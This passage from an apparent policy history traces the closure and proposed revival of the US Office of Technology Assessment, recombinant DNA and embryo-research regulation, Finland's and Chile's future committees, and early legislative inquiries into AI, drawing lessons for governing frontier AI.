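Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 and promised to shrink government, beginning with Congress. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, argued that the office duplicated work that others could do. He named the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes; the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions; the National Academy of Sciences; and private contractors. Packard admitted that the office had done a good job, but thought it had outgrown its usefulness and spread into subjects beyond science.

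Slowness was probably the most common complaint, even among supporters. A full study often took 18 months or longer, and some arrived after Congress had already decided. Robert Walker, a Republican who chaired the House science committee, said in 2001 that late reports might have had intellectual value but did not help Congress do its job. The office's defenders replied that its staff also gave briefings, testified and informally advised committees during a study.

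Many Republicans also suspected that the office leaned left. Democrats had controlled the House throughout the office's existence, so most requests came from Democratic chairs, even if the senior Republican on the committee had agreed to them. Keiper thought this suspicion was the main reason Republicans later opposed reviving the office, though it was not Packard's main argument in 1995.

Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, replied to critics who said the technology office duplicated other agencies' work. He argued that the General Accounting Office employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the Congressional Research Service was busy with members' requests. Both agencies also faced cuts. Jon Peha, an engineering professor, later argued that the National Academies usually bring experts together to agree on a recommendation, but many members of Congress want to see the arguments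 for each option and decide for themselves.

Some Republicans tried to save part of the office. Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its analysts and money into the Congressional Research Service. This would have cut 50 of the office's 190 jobs and reduced its budget from $22 million to $15 million. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the House adopted a transfer. The committee opposed it, arguing that the two organisations worked so differently that a merger would harm the research service. The final law did not include a transfer and gave the office $3.6 million to close down.

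The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that too few members ever used the office. The federation is a think tank that keeps the office's archive and wants to revive the office, so it has little reason to play down how popular the office was. The explanation also fits the office's rules, under which only committee chairs, the board and the director could start a study. An ordinary member therefore had little direct reason to defend its budget.

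Congress did not repeal the 1972 Act, so its provisions on the office's structure and powers remain law. In theory, Congress could reopen the office just by appropriating money and appointing a new board. It did something similar with the Administrative Conference of the United States, an advisory agency that lost its funding in 1995 and got it back in 2009. However, the law that closed the technology office referred to its "abolition", so the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might want to state clearly its intent to reopen the office.

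### Parliamentary offices in Europe

France, the UK and Germany set up their own versions while the American office was still open, and all three remained open after it closed. France's parliamentary office, OPECST, dates from 1983. Its members are 18 deputies and 18 senators, who hold hearings and write the reports themselves with help from staff and scientists. One deputy, Christian Bataille, wrote its 1990 report on nuclear waste and then helped turn it into a law in 1991. At least one legislator therefore knows the subject of each report well and wants something done about it. But because the author is a politician, readers may find the report harder to trust as neutral analysis.

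Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 with charitable donations, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. The office is best known for its four-page briefings, which members are more likely to read than a book-length study. Germany's parliament has used a technology assessment office called TAB since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs TAB under contract, and the parliament's research committee chooses the topics. TAB's long studies are closest to the American model, but parliament does not employ the researchers directly.

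Some European offices also ask ordinary citizens to study a technology and give their views. Sclove wanted a new American office to do the same, partly to make the value judgements explicit. Former staff of the old office denied that it had ignored the public, though one conceded that the way it consulted organised groups could be slow and still leave some people out.

### The auditors take over part of the work

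After 1995 Congress asked the National Academies for more studies, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. In 2001 Congress told its auditor, the General Accounting Office (renamed the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, in 2004), to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. The office studied the use of fingerprints and other biometric data at the border and published the results in November 2002.

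The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, fewer than the Office of Technology Assessment sometimes published in a single year. This was partly due to a lack of money. In 2004, for example, the House rejected a proposal to give GAO $30 million for a technology assessment centre. Congress became more interested in 2018, and in 2019 GAO created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which started with 49 staff and planned to grow to as many as 140.

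GAO has a strong reputation for careful work, but technology assessment is only one of the team's jobs. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, argued that GAO's reports offered few policy options and that it had less in-house expertise than the old office. A 2018 Washington Post editorial argued that GAO's culture of audits and investigations was a poor fit for technology assessment. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023), however, suggested that the team could grow if committees came to rely on it.

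The GAO team still has no statute of its own. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, published two draft bills for members to introduce, neither of which would bring back the old office. The first would write the GAO team into law and fund it, according to the commission's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026). Under the *Tech FUTURES Act bill* (2026), any member or committee could ask the team to help analyse a technology assessment that the president or an agency had sent to Congress. The second would create a congressional science and technology adviser to help offices and committees find expertise, according to the commission's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026).

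### The bill of October 2026

Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has led most of the recent attempts to restore the office. In 2019 House Democrats proposed $6 million to restart it (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). The House approved the money, but the final budget left it out. Takano argued that senators had struggled to ask relevant questions at the 2018 hearings with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reboot of Capitol Hill’s Tech Squad Proposed by Bipartisan Group*. He also wanted to change how the office worked.

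His 2019 bill had the support of 51 Democrats and one Republican but died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019). The 2022 version had the support of 32 Democrats and no Republicans and also died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022). In 2023 a Republican senator, Thom Tillis, joined the Democrat Ben Ray Luján in sponsoring a Senate version, according to U.S. Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology Access and Knowledge*. The bill did not advance either.

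Takano's co-sponsors in 2026 are three Democrats, Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. Takano said in U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) that Congress could not keep "flying blind into the future". The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). It could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year, and would have to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work.

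These changes respond to the complaints of 1995 but also create new problems. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them. An engineer on a year's leave could be very useful to Congress, but might be assessing a past and future employer. Two weeks is also too short for the panels and outside reviews that helped the old office earn both parties' trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes the quick answers as one of two services, with longer assessments continuing. That seems sensible, but a careless quick answer could still damage the reputation of the longer studies.

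Takano's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) went further into how the office would choose its work. Any member could have requested a study, not just committee chairs, and the office would have had to divide its studies equally between the parties as far as possible. The leaders of both parties would have jointly appointed the board, and staff could have given briefings and helped with bills without the board's review. These changes would have given more members a reason to value the office. But in 1984 the Heritage Foundation had complained most strongly of bias in work that the board had not requested or reviewed.

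The 2026 bill does not specify funding. The most recent funding request was for $6 million, less than a fifth of the old office's final full-year budget, adjusted for inflation. The sponsors introduced the bill with about two months left in the current Congress, and if it does not pass by early January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether advice was what Congress lacked

Supporters of a new office argue that Congress now gets too much of its technical advice from the industry. Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) reports that the six largest technology companies employ about one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) describes AI company lobbyists offering members ready-made bills. One would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than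 $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A member without expert help might not realise how many risks that threshold excludes.

This is a good argument for independent advice, but it does not show that a lack of advice is the main reason Congress has failed to act. When Congress had its own technology office, it used some of its advice and ignored the rest. Besides the polygraph law, the office's options for replacing the Social Security Administration's computers helped Congress save several hundred million dollars. The office's 1993 drug study found that government laboratories had no way to protect the public's investment in new medicines. By then, committees had worried about drug prices for more than 30 years, so the lack of a report was probably not the main reason they had failed to act.

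A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center called Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world" and argued that the main problem was the gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb. The National Academy of Public Administration reached a similar conclusion that year in a study Congress had requested. It found that committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015. The number of hearings fell by 63% between the Congress that began in 1979 and the one that ended in early 2017. Members' personal offices were also spending more of their fixed budgets on answering constituents, which left fewer people to work on policy.

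The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and creating an adviser's office to help committees recruit their own technical experts. It did not evaluate whether to reopen the old office. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, said reopening it would not necessarily be a terrible idea, but that Congress had chosen not to for 25 years. He doubted there was enough support to sustain it.

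Weak demand does not prove that Congress had enough advice. Members may not ask for help with a problem they do not know about, and a committee that has lost its technical staff may be the least able to notice what it is missing. An office that could warn Congress before anyone asked might help. The old office's director could propose studies in consultation with its board. But someone on the committee would still need time to read the warning and act on it, so funding a new office would probably achieve more if Congress also funded committee staff.

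Much of the important evidence about AI is inside private companies, a problem the old office rarely faced with polygraphs. The 1972 Act requires government agencies to give the office information when it asks, but puts no such general duty on companies. The board could issue subpoenas if a majority agreed. The Act also bars the office from running laboratories or test facilities, and Takano's 2023 bill would have kept that ban. Under those rules, the office could review other people's tests of a frontier model but could not run its own laboratory to test one.

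## 1973–2015: how legislatures dealt with gene splicing and embryo research

In 1974, the year Congress's technology office began work, American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop some experiments in gene splicing (recombinant DNA research), which joins DNA from different organisms. The US government then wrote safety rules for this research, but Congress never passed a law applying them to everyone. Britain's Parliament, by contrast, passed a law on human embryo research in 1990 that banned some experiments and set up an authority to license the rest.

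### Scientists pause some of their own work

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to object, and Berg postponed that step. In 1973, biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that a new enzyme could splice DNA from different sources. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

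In July 1974, Berg's committee asked scientists to put off experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. It urged caution with animal DNA but did not ask for a wider halt. It also called for an international meeting and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research.

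About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The organisers had invited them for their expertise, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. An activist group sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, thought that the lawyers had more effect. On the last evening they warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation, which made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The next day, after a pause of about seven months, the scientists agreed to resume most of the gene-splicing work, with precautions that depended on the likely hazard. Only four or five people voted against.

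### Who had to follow the guidelines

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference statement as temporary rules for federally supported laboratories. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH's director later that year, issued full guidelines in June 1976. They sorted experiments by hazard, required stronger containment for the more dangerous ones, and prohibited some altogether. Physical containment had four levels, from P1 to P4. Biological containment meant using weakened organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

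At first the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies then agreed to require compliance in the work they funded. The agencies could enforce the rules by withdrawing grants. They had no such hold over companies that paid for their own research, but most industries chose to comply.

NIH was also the main funder of the research it was now overseeing, so it had a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. It did not want to become a regulator, and the head of the office that ran the guidelines had a staff of one. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the insulin gene using a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and started again with another plasmid. An NIH official had taken a phone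 call about the experiment in March and forgotten it until October, and NIH's leaders learned what had happened from a journalist. The experiment did no known harm, but a Senate subcommittee questioned the scientists about it in public that November.

The guidelines were also hard to change. According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, they needed revision within six months, but NIH had not included a procedure for revising them. The revised guidelines took effect only in January 1979. They exempted many experiments that scientists by then considered harmless, and set out how NIH could make further changes. NIH also added 14 members to the advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists. By July 1981, NIH had exempted most work with the laboratory strain of bacteria used in about 80% of studies.

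### Why Congress did not pass a law

In May 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could apply the guidelines to all recombinant DNA research. Members introduced 12 bills in the Congress of 1977–78. Some would have licensed laboratories, and at least one would have stopped the research until a study of the risks was complete. Four committees held hearings. The main bill in each chamber got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

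One reason was that many scientists had become less worried. Experts on infectious disease thought the standard laboratory strain was unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ, but the molecular biologists who drafted the guidelines had consulted few of them. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of the people who had first raised the alarm were now lobbying against the strictest proposals. Biologists had called for action at a Gordon Conference in 1973, but 137 delegates at the 1977 conference wrote to Congress to oppose the Senate bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

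Scientists also disliked how much control the Senate bill gave outsiders. According to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, its sponsor, Edward Kennedy, wanted an 11-member national commission with six non-biologists. The local committees that would approve individual experiments would also have had lay members. One critic said this would "delegate too much authority to lay people".

The two chambers disagreed about whether national law should preempt, or override, state and local law. The House bill would have overridden stricter local rules, while Kennedy wanted cities and states to be free to go further. Universities also lobbied on the bills. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, one senior House member asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new version, although the committee used a different one.

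It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most. As fears faded, members probably had less reason to compromise on their other disagreements. The guidelines already covered most of the research, which may also have weakened the case for a law. Fredrickson had wanted a mild national law in late 1977, but after the revision he hoped Congress would not try again. Congress also did not act on a 1980 bill that would only have required companies and privately funded laboratories to tell the government what they were doing.

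The lack of a law does not seem to have caused a disaster, but this is weak evidence that voluntary rules are enough for a dangerous technology. The feared epidemics turned out to be much less likely than some scientists had thought in 1974. Nobody found out how companies would have behaved if following the guidelines had meant giving up a valuable product.

### Cambridge asks its residents

Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a law on gene splicing, which Congress did not do. In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. After two public hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The moratorium lasted about six months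 while a review board studied the question.

In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), city manager James Sullivan rejected filling the board with a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral residents because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists because it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. The city chose residents instead, including a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. The board could hire scientific consultants and ask the universities for their laboratory plans.

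The board's members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. They unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some additional safeguards. Harvard scientists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who disagreed about the research, both praised the board's work in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*.

All nine councillors voted for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which applied to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever funded it. It created a city committee to review proposals and visit laboratories. It also banned the most hazardous class of experiments and required laboratories to test whether their organisms resisted common antibiotics. Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close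 the laboratory. The city therefore had legal powers over private research that NIH lacked.

In 1981 the council passed further rules, aimed mainly at companies, by 8 votes to 1, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Vellucci cast the only vote against, still arguing that the work did not belong in a crowded city. The biotechnology company Biogen opened a laboratory in Cambridge soon afterwards, and about 130 companies now hold permits for biological research there. The head of the city's biosafety committee told Cambridge Day that clear oversight had helped attract Biogen. It may have helped, but Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were probably a bigger attraction. The permits are better evidence that local rules did not drive the industry away.

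The board worked well partly because it had enough time and a narrow question, which was whether P3 experiments might harm public health in one city. It could also build on the national guidelines, and the council had the power to turn the board's advice into law.

### The Warnock Committee and the 14-day limit

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. The technique also gave scientists human embryos to study. In 1982 the British government asked a 16-member committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend what the law should allow.

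The committee reported in 1984. Most members wanted to allow research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under a licensing body created by statute. Around then, the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body will form. From about that point an embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people consider this the beginning of an individual. Others think an embryo deserves full protection from fertilisation, and three members of the committee opposed all embryo research. The limit gave Parliament a compromise that scientists could follow and inspectors could check, though it could not settle that disagreement.

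Parliament took six years to act. In 1985 MPs voted by a large majority for a bill that would have stopped embryo research, but it ran out of time. Two medical organisations set up a voluntary licensing authority that year, partly to show that scientists could accept limits. When the government introduced its own bill, it let MPs choose between a ban and licensed research. They chose licensed research in April 1990, by 364 votes to 193. Voluntary rules therefore preceded a law in Britain instead of taking its place, as they did in the United States.

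### What Parliament decided and what it left to the authority

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. Parliament itself decided what no licence could permit, including keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first, and placing a human embryo in an animal.

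The UK Parliament left individual cases to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The HFEA licenses and inspects fertility clinics and research projects. It can approve research only for purposes listed in the law, and only if it is satisfied that the project needs to use human embryos. A research licence lasts no more than three years.

The health secretary appoints all the HFEA's members, for up to three years at a time. The chair and deputy chair cannot be doctors, people who have worked with embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, or people who have helped decide to fund such research. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must come from these groups, so the HFEA always has some experts and a lay majority. This gives it some protection against capture by the clinics, though lay members still depend on experts to explain the science.

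The HFEA can add conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. Its staff can enter and search premises with a warrant. A court can imprison someone for up to two years for working without a licence, or up to ten years for doing something that no licence can allow. Clinics also have a strong commercial reason to comply, because they cannot legally offer IVF without a licence.

### How Parliament updated the rules for mitochondrial donation

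Mitochondria, which produce most of a cell's energy, have a small amount of their own DNA. Children inherit it from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe and incurable disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors combine the parents' nuclear DNA with healthy mitochondria from another woman's egg. The law did not let clinics put the resulting embryo into a patient, but Parliament had amended the Act in 2008 so that ministers could permit this through regulations if both chambers approved.

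The HFEA set up a panel of scientists, which reviewed the safety of the techniques in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent research body, published an ethical review in 2012. The HFEA also ran a public consultation and told ministers in 2013 that it had found general support. The government consulted on draft regulations in 2014 and put a final version before Parliament that December, according to the Council's *UK approves regulation on mitochondrial DNA donation* (2015).

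The House of Commons approved the regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, according to UK Parliament's *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation* (2015). The parties gave MPs a free vote, although The Irish Times' *British MPs vote in favour of ‘three-person embryo’ law* noted that the leaderships of both main parties openly supported the change. Three weeks later, Lord Deben asked the House of Lords to block the regulations, citing doubts about safety and about whether they complied with European and British law. The Lords rejected this by 280 votes to 48, according to UK Parliament's *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation* (2015), and then agreed to the regulations.

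Even after the votes, a clinic needed a licence from the HFEA to use the techniques, and the HFEA had to approve each patient's case. It licensed the first clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. In July 2025 doctors there reported the births of eight babies.

Parliament had updated the law in a similar way before. During the 2015 debate, Lord Hunt recalled asking the Lords 14 years earlier to let scientists use embryos to study diseases such as Parkinson's and diabetes, according to Hansard's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015 Debate* (2015). Some changes did not need Parliament. HFEA's *The regulation of scientific developments* (2022) describes how the HFEA allowed the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of embryos for research. Nobody would implant those embryos, so the project did not breach the existing prohibitions.

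Other parts of the law have been harder to change. The 14-day limit is in the Act itself, so extending it would require a new act. For more than 20 years this hardly mattered, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in a laboratory. In 2016 two research groups kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and the limit began to restrict what scientists could do. In 2023 the HFEA asked the government to modernise the Act, but it had received no formal response when PoliticsHome published an article on the subject. In 2026 the Nuffield Council had a working group on the limit. Its chair, Devaney (2026), argued in *Regulate to Innovate* for strong ethical and regulatory principles.

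### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The British system had advantages that AI regulators would not have. The HFEA oversees only about a hundred clinics and a smaller number of research projects, all at known addresses. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which also makes proposals to license AI developers more practical than they might sound. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can copy and run it. A licensing authority would have much less control over the use of such a model than over its training.

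AI is also harder to inspect than embryo research. An HFEA inspector can check how many embryos a laboratory has, how old they are and what the patients agreed to. An AI inspector could visit a data centre and read the training records, but developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. A statute could make the AI Security Institute's voluntary tests compulsory, though the tests might still miss dangerous abilities.

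Nothing in AI corresponds to the 14-day limit. Legislators could limit the computing power used to train a model, which is fairly easy to measure. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a fixed limit would gradually allow more capable models. A ban on AGI or superintelligence would address people's worries more directly, but inspectors might not discover that a system was covered by the ban until the developer had built it.

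Mitochondrial donation took about four years to go from the first scientific review to the votes in Parliament. That was a long wait for the families affected, but the technique changed little in the meantime and the delay put nobody else at risk. Several generations of AI models could appear in four years. An AI law could keep the main prohibitions in the statute and let a regulator adjust technical limits without waiting for Parliament. Legislators would have to trust the regulator with more important decisions than they gave the HFEA.

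The American approach would be even harder to apply to AI, because frontier AI companies do not depend on government grants. The biologists at Asilomar also had fairly little money at stake in 1975, when the biotechnology industry barely existed, and they had to pause for only a few months. An AI company that paused alone could lose customers and staff to its competitors, so it would probably want a law that made them pause too.

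The rules on lay members would be easier to copy. Parliament or Congress could require a lay majority on an AI authority and bar anyone who had worked for a developer from chairing it. The HFEA has been able to call on university scientists who did not work for the clinics it licensed. An AI authority would need to find or train experts who were similarly independent, and might have to offer them salaries competitive with those at AI companies.

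## 1993–2022: parliamentary committees for the future and the first inquiries into AI

In 1993 Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, set up a Committee for the Future to study long-term changes in society and technology. It does not usually handle bills. Chile's Senate has a similar committee that does handle bills, and its work led to a 2021 constitutional amendment protecting brain activity. Between 2017 and 2022, temporary bodies in the UK, Germany, the European Union and the United States studied AI. All four had closed by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

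### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland went into a severe recession in the early 1990s, after the Soviet bloc collapsed. The crisis had caught the country unprepared, and many members of parliament wanted the government to look further ahead. According to Koskimaa and Raunio's *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (2020), two members with backgrounds at Helsinki University of Technology, Eero Paloheimo of the Greens and Martti Tiuri of the National Coalition, won cross-party support for a regular government report on the future and a temporary committee to respond to it.

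Some opponents argued that the existing committees could think about the long term as part of their normal work. Others disliked having a permanent committee with no say over laws or budgets. In December 1999 the Constitutional Law Committee voted 13–4 against making the committee permanent, but the full parliament approved the change by 96 votes to 73.

The committee has 17 members, and parties share the seats in proportion to their strength. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *The Committee for the Future, Finnish Parliament researches long-term issues* (2014) described it as representing all parties, although proportional allocation does not guarantee a very small party a seat. The committee's counterpart in the government is the prime minister, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*. When Koskimaa and Raunio studied the committee, it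 had four clerks and about €70,000 a year for research.

Once every four-year term, the government sends parliament a report on the future. The government chooses the theme, such as the ageing population, climate or the future of work. The committee hears dozens of experts, mostly academics, and writes a reply of about the same length. The reply can include resolutions, which become instructions to the government once the full parliament approves them. The government reports every year on what it has done about them.

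A resolution stays in force until the committee ends it, even if an election brings in a new government. This gives the committee an unusual way to keep a subject under consideration. However, many resolutions are so general, and involve so many ministries, that it is hard to tell whether the government has followed them.

Between 2000 and 2018 the committee sent 82 formal statements to other committees, and only one was about legislation. It spent more of its time on projects its members chose, and published 76 reports on subjects from nanotechnology to local democracy. Members had less reason to follow a party line because they were not voting on laws. But other politicians rarely had time to read the reports, many of which were over 100 pages long.

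Koskimaa and Raunio saw a trade-off in this way of working. By avoiding divisive subjects, the committee's members could keep cooperating, but parliament could easily ignore the committee. Taking on more of these subjects would attract more attention but might split the members into government and opposition, as in any other committee. The researchers thought the committee had survived partly because it did not threaten anyone.

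### How much influence the committee has had

Arter surveyed and interviewed the committee's members for *The Model for Parliaments in the Future?* (2000). Few people believed the committee had much direct influence on parliament, but members valued it as a place to learn about long-term problems and discuss them openly.

In 2019, Koskimaa and Raunio interviewed 14 current and former committee members and officials. Some thought that ideas from the committee's reports on welfare reform, digital education and population had later appeared in government programmes. Four of the six prime ministers appointed since 2000 had served on the committee. One of them, Jyrki Katainen, said it had significantly affected his later political priorities. But nearly all the interviewees had worked in parliament or on the committee, so they may have been inclined to think it mattered. The future prime ministers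 may also have joined because they were already interested in long-term policy.

Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025) reduced this second problem in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?* by comparing the same politicians' speeches before, during and after their time on the committee. They found that membership led to roughly one more sentence about the future in every 300 spoken in the full parliament. The effect was statistically significant but small, and talking about the future does not necessarily lead to different decisions.

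The committee may have had more effect on how the government plans. Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, found that it had pushed ministries to do more work on long-term risks and to make that work public. One interviewee contrasted this with Sweden, where new governments have usually stopped their predecessors' projects on the future. Koskimaa and Raunio described the committee's direct effects on policy as "selective at best" and noted that these were hard to separate from the ministries' work.

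The committee later replied to a government report that set out four scenarios for 2045, including one dominated by technology giants. Its reply, Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), covered AI agents and who is responsible when an agent makes a decision on its own. One expert told the committee about AI systems that could improve themselves, and predicted a race between systems that provide services and systems that attack them. The committee also asked whether AI was making it harder for young people to find work. An expert reported a 16% fall in early-career employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI, but no similar effect in Finland.

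The government now delivers its report in two parts, so that parliament can comment on the scenarios before the government sets out its policies. This should help with an old complaint that the committee's replies arrived at the end of the term, when parliament was busy with other things. But only seven of the 16 other committees invited to comment on the scenarios did so, and the Finance Committee was not one of them. Several ministries also told the committee that their work on the future did not systematically feed into budgets. The committee was discussing self-improving AI but had little influence over what Finland would spend to prepare for it.

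By the time of Koskimaa and Raunio's second study, seven other parliaments had committees for the future: those of Austria, Brazil, Chile, Iceland, Lithuania, the Philippines and Uruguay. The futurist Jerome Glenn has since taken proposals on AGI to such committees.

### Chile protects brain activity in its constitution

The Chilean Senate's committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation examines bills on these subjects. The Senate also hosts Congreso Futuro, an annual event where scientists speak to politicians and the public. Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University, has spoken there. He and his colleagues wanted governments to recognise five new human rights, including the privacy of brain data and protection against biased algorithms.

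On 7 October 2020, five senators proposed adding some of this protection to the constitution. According to the official record, the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383*, they worried that devices connected to the brain could let others read or manipulate people's thoughts. About six weeks earlier, Elon Musk's company Neuralink had shown a pig with a wireless brain implant. The senators' draft prohibited anyone from using technology to increase, reduce or disturb a person's physical or mental integrity without consent. Only a law could limit this right.

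The committee heard from Yuste and from the science minister, university leaders, philosophers and lawyers, and reported on 4 December, after less than two months. The amendment needed the support of two-thirds of the serving members of Congress. According to *NeuroRights in Chile*, a page by the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigned for the amendment, both chambers approved it unanimously. It became law in October 2021.

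The final wording was broader and less strict, and it dropped the senators' direct ban on acting without consent. It requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity, and it requires an ordinary law to set the conditions for using technology on people. That law must give special protection to brain activity and information from it.

A separate bill was supposed to define the new rights in detail, but the Chamber of Deputies was still discussing it when *AI and Neurotechnology Regulation in Chile*, by Arriagada-Bruneau, Wajnerman and López-Silva, compared the country's laws on AI and brain technology. Congress had found it much easier to agree on a principle than on the rules. It probably helped that the principle cost almost nobody any money, since few companies were selling brain devices in Chile.

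The senators had put the amendment in a part of the constitution that people can enforce by going directly to court. Guido Girardi, the senator who had led the campaign, later used this route against Emotiv, an American company whose headset records electrical activity in the brain. He had bought one and complained about how the company stored and used his data. On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour, ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

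The amendment therefore had some legal effect even without the more detailed law. But this was one case, brought by the amendment's best-known supporter. The court also relied on existing rules about consent to scientific research, so it is hard to know whether he would have lost without the amendment. Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, criticised the reform and examined the ruling partly because it had attracted attention abroad.

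Chile's lower chamber has a committee on the future and science, which worked on a general AI bill with the science ministry and academics. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, committee members strengthened the bill's privacy rules and changed how it classified risks. The chamber passed the bill in October 2025, and the Senate was still considering it in May 2026. Finland's committee could write a report on AI, but another committee would have to amend a bill like this one.

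### Four early inquiries into AI

The first major AI inquiries were temporary, and none of the four bodies could pass a law or order a company to do anything.

| Body | Members | Period | Powers | One recommendation and its result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | 13 members of the Lords | June 2017 to April 2018 | Took evidence and advised the government, which had to reply | A world summit on AI ethics by the end of 2019: not held |
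| German Bundestag's commission on AI | 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts | September 2018 to October 2020 | Advised the Bundestag | Better involvement of employees when companies introduce AI: partly in a 2021 law |
| European Parliament's special committee on AI in a digital age | 33 members of the European Parliament | September 2020 to May 2022 | Proposed a non-binding resolution to the Parliament | Rules based on the risk of each use: in the 2024 AI Act, but proposed before the committee reported |
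| US National Security Commission on AI | 15 commissioners, 12 of them chosen by members of Congress | August 2018 to October 2021 | Advised the president and Congress | Shared computing for researchers: a pilot programme from 2024 |

The House of Lords committee, chaired by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The committee wanted the government to host a summit in London by the end of 2019, where countries, companies and researchers would agree on a common framework for the ethical use of AI. The government did not hold one. It hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but that meeting was about the safety of frontier models and was more likely a response to the success of ChatGPT than to the committee's report.

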